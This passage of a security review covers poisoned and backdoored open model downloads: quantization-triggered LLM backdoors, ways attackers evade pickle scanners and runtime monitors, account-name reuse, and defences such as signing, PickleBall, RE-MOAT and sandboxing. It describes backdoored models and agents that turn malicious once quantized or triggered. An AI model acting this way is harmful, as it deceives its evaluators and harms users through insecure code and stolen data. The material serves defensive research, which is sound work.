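At full precision, all three attacked coding models wrote secure code more often than the originals. For Llama, the rate rose from 71.5% to 99.9%. Someone choosing a model by its security scores could therefore prefer the malicious one.

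An attacker can target several GGUF types at once, so they don't have to guess which one people will use. The researchers built one version of the Llama model to target nine types, and the share of secure code fell to between 11% and 44% in all of them. The attack is less reliable outside GGUF. With two other methods, it still produced insecure code, but the advertising almost disappeared.

Later work has mostly strengthened these results. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, changed the training to widen the gap between good and bad answers. They report success rates of up to 86% for refusals, 92% for advertising and 98% for making a model comply with harmful requests. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, attacked models that translate English into Ukrainian. When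 translating invented military messages, one quantized model swapped friend and foe up to 85% of the time, while its full-precision version made no such errors.

Liu and Tsai ran the published GGUF attack code on a model with 500 million parameters and did not get a working attack. They call this run preliminary, so it is weak evidence against the method, but the failure suggests that the attack may take some care to set up.

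### Defences against these models

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing can break the attack. The repair step leaves weights at values that only just round the way the attacker wants, so noise pushes some of them across a rounding boundary. In the toy model, if noise moves two of the weights from 0.34 to 0.36, they round to 0.4, the sum becomes 1.1, and the model refuses again.

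For Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code after quantization from 18.5% to 97.5%, with little effect on the benchmarks. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to write code. The right amount varies between models. In the GGUF experiments, 0.001 worked well for a Qwen model but made Llama-3.1-8B noticeably worse, and 0.0001 was enough for the Llama model. A volunteer who converts many models would have to tune the noise for each one. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing the internal changes that quantization causes when a model processes harmless inputs, which doesn't require knowing what the attack does.

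Plain quantization does not reliably remove an ordinary backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on models that process images and text. In some models the backdoor kept working, including one where it still succeeded 96% of the time at 4 bits. In the others, quantization removed the backdoor but left the model useless.

### What repeating the conversion oneself achieves

People who convert a model themselves don't have to trust a conversion service or a stranger. They also don't need to match anyone else's file, so the missing records that hampered Liu and Tsai hardly matter to them. The main drawback is a larger download. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at 16 bits, roughly three times the size of a 4-bit copy.

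Users who convert models themselves still have to trust the conversion software. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has tampered with a quantization tool or service, and a user who runs such a tool on their own machine gets the same backdoor.

Repeating the conversion does not protect against an original model built to behave differently once its weights are rounded. A user who quantized it correctly would still activate the hidden behaviour. Someone who repeated the conversion to check a published copy would get a perfect match and might wrongly conclude that the copy was safe.

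A loader can quantize the weights as it reads them, in which case there is no second file to check. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an agent that behaved normally at full precision and maliciously at 4 bits, although the weights on disk were identical and only a loading option differed.

Egashira and colleagues recommend testing the quantized model itself, and they want hubs to do the same for the models they host. *AGENTQ* suggests running the same model at full precision and at each quantization setting, and looking for differences. This comparison should catch a model that starts advertising in most of its answers once quantized, but it could easily miss the agent in *AGENTQ*, which needed a trigger as well as quantization. At 4 bits, the attack occurred in all 30 trials with a trigger hidden in a tool's output and in none of the 30 trials without it.

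## What is known about scanning, signing, isolation and review

An exact conversion reproduces whatever the author hid in the original, so people who download models need protections beyond a safe weight format. They can scan the files, check a signature, run the model in isolation, or review the parts of the repository that a person can read. Researchers have tested scanners and restricted loaders on hundreds of malicious files, but there is much less evidence on how well signing or manual review works in practice.

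### How pickle scanners work and how attackers evade them

A pickle scanner reads the file's instructions without executing them and checks the functions they would call against a list. If the list is a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, the scanner misses any dangerous function that nobody has added. A scanner that uses an allowlist of functions known to be safe flags every harmless model that needs something unusual. Hugging Face's scanner uses both lists and shows the user any functions that are on neither.

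In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Liu, Meng and colleagues tried to get malicious files past four scanners: the open-source tools PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's scanner, and an online scanner from the security company Protect AI.

| Method | Cases found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap the pickle in an archive or compression that the scanner doesn't open | 22 loading paths in five frameworks | All four scanners missed 19 |
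| Make the scanner stop with an error | 9 | All four scanners missed 7 |
| Call a little-known function that does something dangerous internally | 133 functions | Protect AI's scanner missed 89%, the others nearly all |

Joblib, a Python library for saving objects, can wrap a pickle in compression as it saves it. Joblib opens the compressed file normally, but the scanners no longer recognise it as a pickle. PyTorch likewise still opens an old type of archive that it no longer produces. These tests used one of the most easily recognised dangerous functions, so the scanners failed because they didn't look inside the wrapping. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 exploited a similar gap.

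The little-known functions are a harder problem. A scanner may block Python's function for running text as code but miss one in a numerical library that does the same thing internally. The researchers searched three popular libraries and Python's standard library for such functions, and had a language model write and test the exploits. This automated process produced 104 of the 133. Only 68 of the 133 let an attacker run arbitrary code, so the 89% figure somewhat overstates the danger. Most of the rest read or write files, though that can be enough to steal a key.

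In a test by Kellas and colleagues, by contrast, ModelScan caught 75 of 84 malicious models (89%). Their collection included real and synthetic examples, many using well-known methods, whereas Liu and colleagues designed their files to get past scanners. Scanners therefore seem fairly good at catching copies of old attacks but poor at stopping someone who tests a file against them before uploading it, which anyone can do with the open-source scanners.

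Protect AI updated its scanner after receiving some of the reports, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Some developers were unwilling to close the gaps in the loading software. The maintainers of TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, considered one of the loading paths an intentional feature. NVIDIA fixed one path in NeMo but put off fixing another for a year because the fix would have made the software unusable.

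When Hugging Face's scanner lists functions it can't classify, the user has to decide whether they are dangerous. Liu and colleagues argue that many of the dangerous functions have harmless-looking names, and that people who see these warnings on harmless models will eventually stop reading them. They did not test the second claim on users, but it seems likely. Digregorio and colleagues found that most frameworks and hubs only partly addressed the risks, often by shifting responsibility to the user.

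### Why scanners overlook the rest of the repository

A pickle scanner has nothing to check in a repository that stores all its weights in data-only formats. Pickled weights are relatively easy to scan because a legitimate file needs few functions, so an unusual call is suspicious. Custom Python code opens files, downloads data and calls other libraries for ordinary reasons, so the same call there is much weaker evidence of an attack.

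Configuration files and chat templates are even harder to scan. A configuration value is plain text that becomes dangerous only if a particular loader version uses it as the name of something to run. A poisoned template uses the same kinds of conditions and text as a legitimate one. Judging these files would require knowing what each one is supposed to do. This is a large part of why the hub's scanners missed the cryptocurrency miners. For the same reason, a clean scan becomes less informative as pickle becomes rarer.

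### How model signing works

A signature doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. It lets a user check who published a set of files and whether the files have changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard for signing models in June 2025. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, it works like this:

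1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, including the configuration and tokenizer files, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. A single signature covers every file, because changing any file changes its hash.
3. It saves the signed manifest as a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

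If an attacker changed one byte of the 84-byte safetensors file, or added one line to a chat template, the last step would fail.

Attackers can steal private keys, so the project recommends a method that doesn't use a long-lived key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the publisher proves an existing identity, such as a developer's account, and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature and the certificate. A company can watch this log for models signed in its name without permission. To verify a model, the user has to specify which identity they expect to have signed it.

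Which files the manifest covers matters because many attacks leave the weights unchanged. By contrast, *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an encrypted version of safetensors with a signature in the weight file's own header. That signature can't reveal a change to a chat template in a separate file. The proposal was mainly meant to stop people from copying private models.

### What a valid signature leaves open

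Signing protects users against someone who alters files on a mirror site, or who has stolen a publisher's hub password but can't sign as the publisher. It doesn't protect them against a malicious publisher. If Mir2k had signed the models that contained hidden trojans, the signatures would have been valid, because the files came from Mir2k. A reputable company that unknowingly trained a model on poisoned documents would also produce a valid signature.

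Signing also doesn't verify conversions. When a volunteer converts a model to GGUF, the original maker's signature doesn't cover the new copy, and the volunteer's signature proves only who made it, not that it is faithful to the original.

A signature also helps only if people check it and are suspicious when it is missing. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalog and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. But as long as many legitimate models remain unsigned, an attacker can leave out the signature without raising much suspicion.

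### Why an account name is weak evidence

Without a signature, most people judge a model's origin by the account name in its address. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, Unit 42, 2025) showed that when an organization deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name and upload a different model at the old address.

If the original model has disappeared, programs that use it stop working, which at least warns their developers. Developers get no such warning if the company first moved its models to another account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address keep working. If the company deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs download the attacker's model without showing an error.

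Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When they deployed the model through the service, they gained access to the environment where it ran. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

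Data-only weights would not prevent this kind of replacement. A signature would reveal it if the user checks for the original company's signing identity rather than just any valid signature. Registering an abandoned account name doesn't give the attacker that identity.

### Pinning a model to one revision

Pinning a download to a commit hash also protects against reused account names. The hash is computed from the repository's contents and history, so an attacker who recreates the repository with different files can't realistically reproduce it, and the pinned download fails instead of fetching the attacker's model. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* recommends pinning models and keeping copies in trusted storage. Using a stored copy also avoids the failed download.

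In the Mir2k case, anyone who had pinned the version from before the attacker changed the chat template would have kept the harmless template. They would still have had the trojan, which was already in the file.

Pinning a repository may also leave some of its code unpinned, because a configuration file can point to Python files in a second repository. A commit hash only specifies which version the server should send. A malicious mirror could send altered files for that hash, and the user would find out only if their software checked the files' contents. Finally, a pinned model doesn't receive fixes, so someone has to review each new version and update the pin.

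### Restricting pickle with PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall for models that are available only as pickles PyTorch's restricted loader rejects. It analyses the source code of the library that produced the model, works out which classes and functions a genuine model from that library needs, and allows only those. During loading, it replaces anything else with an empty stand-in and stops if the program tries to use it.

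On a collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, PickleBall blocked all the malicious ones and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones (62.3%). PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and it has to repeat the analysis only when the library changes. It added a median of 1.75% to the time spent reading the pickle.

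How practical PickleBall is depends mainly on the model's library. Its overall false alarm rate of 20.2% sounds too high for everyday use, but 44 of the 51 false alarms came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image recognition models. Many of those files refer to the same library code by inconsistent names. PickleBall loaded 182 of the other 189 models (96%).

An attacker might still combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but they don't rule one out. PickleBall also doesn't cover the other files in a repository, and people who can get the same model as safetensors don't need it.

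### Running a model to see what it does

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, from June 2026, tests a method that doesn't depend on the file format. The researchers' tool, RE-MOAT, runs a model in a container and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. Ordinary models make a narrow range of requests. The researchers ran about 1,600 ordinary models and drew up lists of expected actions, with 27 different entries in total. RE-MOAT flags any action that isn't on the lists.

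RE-MOAT detected all 31 test attacks, although the researchers had written no rules for any of them. The attacks used known flaws and techniques, plus one Keras flaw that was not yet public. The researchers then loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious.

Finding no false alarms among so many files is strong evidence that the true rate is low enough to be useful on a large hub, probably below one in 26,000. The evidence about missed attacks is weaker. The researchers inspected only the flagged files, so nobody knows how many of the rest were malicious. They also excluded about 10,800 files that needed extra software to run, and they tested only loading, although some attacks begin only once the model is in use.

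The trial used only pickle and Keras files, so it has no direct results for safetensors or GGUF. The researchers also turned off protections such as PyTorch's restricted loading, so some of the 23 files might do nothing on an up-to-date machine. The method might produce more false alarms on repositories with custom code, since such code can legitimately do unusual things.

The researchers also compared RE-MOAT with other tools on most of Kellas and colleagues' collection. They relabelled 21 of the "malicious" models as harmless, 18 of them because the models did little more than print a message. The table shows the results with both sets of labels.

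| Tool | Missed, original labels (of 80) | False alarms, original labels (of 254) | Missed, new labels (of 59) | False alarms, new labels (of 275) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 16 | 5 | 35 |
| ModelTracer, which watches for a few suspicious actions | 38 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 96 | 0 | 117 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 52 | 0 | 73 |
| RE-MOAT | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RE-MOAT makes no errors with the new labels but misses about a quarter of the malicious models with the original ones. The new labels are reasonable for a tool meant to detect harmful behavior, because printing a message is harmless. But they unfairly count against the restricted loaders, which correctly rejected files that run untrusted code, whatever the code does.

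RE-MOAT takes little time to run or extend. In the researchers' measurements, setup took up to about 2.3 seconds and monitoring added roughly three seconds at most. An experienced analyst would need one or two working days to add another framework. But an attacker who knows that a hub runs such tests could write code that waits for a certain date or stays inactive when it detects monitoring. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though the researchers knew of no malicious model that behaves this way.

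### What a sandbox can and cannot limit

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, so it can limit the damage from an attack that nobody has recognised. In the Vertex AI demonstration, the reverse shell gave the researchers access only to a dedicated container with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. If a chat model only has to produce text, its sandbox can also block the network and all access to passwords, which leaves malicious code with little to steal and no way to send it out.

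Sandboxing works equally well against code from a pickle, a custom Python file or a flaw in the loader, unless the code can break out of the sandbox. But the model's answers have to leave the sandbox to be useful, so a user can still copy insecure code into a real application or paste a command like the one the Mir2k models printed.

Agents are harder to isolate because they need access to do their work. The shopping agent in Fogel and colleagues' experiment needed the card details and an internet connection to buy anything, and the poisoned template used both to steal the details. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the shop would have prevented this theft, but the agent could still have ordered the wrong item.

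### What users can review themselves

Replacing a chat template with the original maker's version is the easiest form of review, but the vocabulary and weights still need separate checks.

Reading code takes a long time. Kellas and colleagues had to review both the operations in one popular flair model and the library's source code to conclude that the model was harmless, and they consider this too much work for every user to do for every model. While developing RE-MOAT, experienced analysts needed between ten minutes and three hours to decide whether a single unfamiliar action was legitimate. A company can avoid repeating this work by having one person review a version and everyone else pin to it, but an individual who wants to try ten models in an evening won't review each one.

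Testing a model's behaviour works well when the bad behaviour is frequent. The quantized Gemma model mentioned McDonald's in about 75% of its answers, so three test prompts would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one mention. Behaviour that depends on a trigger is much harder to find. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, 1,000 random test prompts have less than a 10% chance of including it, and a secret phrase may never come up. Backdoor detectors can search more efficiently, but so far they have worked reliably only on narrow sets of examples.

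### What official guidance recommends

Security agencies from eight countries, including the US NSA, have published joint advice on these risks. The New Zealand edition is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The NSA lists the guidance under 13 March 2026, and Australia's agency published an earlier version in October 2025. The March revision added a section on testing models' performance, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

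The agencies recommend non-executable and weights-only formats wherever possible, along with safe loading settings, and note that these rarely have significant downsides. But this is only one of 11 kinds of protection they list for models. They also advise organizations to check hashes and signatures, keep a register of approved versions, test models before and during use, and monitor inputs and outputs. They warn that a signature doesn't cover changes made before publication. They also warn that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify", which the evidence on pickle scanners supports.

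Less convincingly, the agencies suggest compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt malware or malicious changes in its weights. This may well destroy hidden malware, but experiments on removing backdoors have had mixed results, and quantization can activate behaviour that was dormant at full precision. The agencies also warn about malicious code in a model's associated components but give no specific advice on chat templates, which language model downloads commonly include.

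### Protections compared by attack route

In the table, "closed" means the protection, properly used, removes what the attack depends on. "Reduced" means it stops some attacks or limits the damage. The first five routes assume the attacker published the model. In the last, someone else replaces an honest publisher's files. "Loader flaws" are bugs that let a configuration file run code. A sandbox counts as reducing the risk from templates and weights because it can limit an agent's actions, but misleading text still reaches the user.

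| Protection | Pickle weights | Custom code | Loader flaws | Altered template or vocabulary | Backdoored weights | Files replaced by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only weights, with a loader that refuses pickle | Closed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Restricted pickle loading | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
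| Scanning weight files | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Refusing custom code and keeping software up to date | Reduced | Closed | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched |
| Sandbox | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched |
| Signature from the expected publisher | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Closed |
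| Pinning to a reviewed revision | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced |
| Reading the custom code | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Using the original maker's template and vocabulary | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Closed | Untouched | Untouched |
| Testing behaviour and using backdoor detectors | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched |
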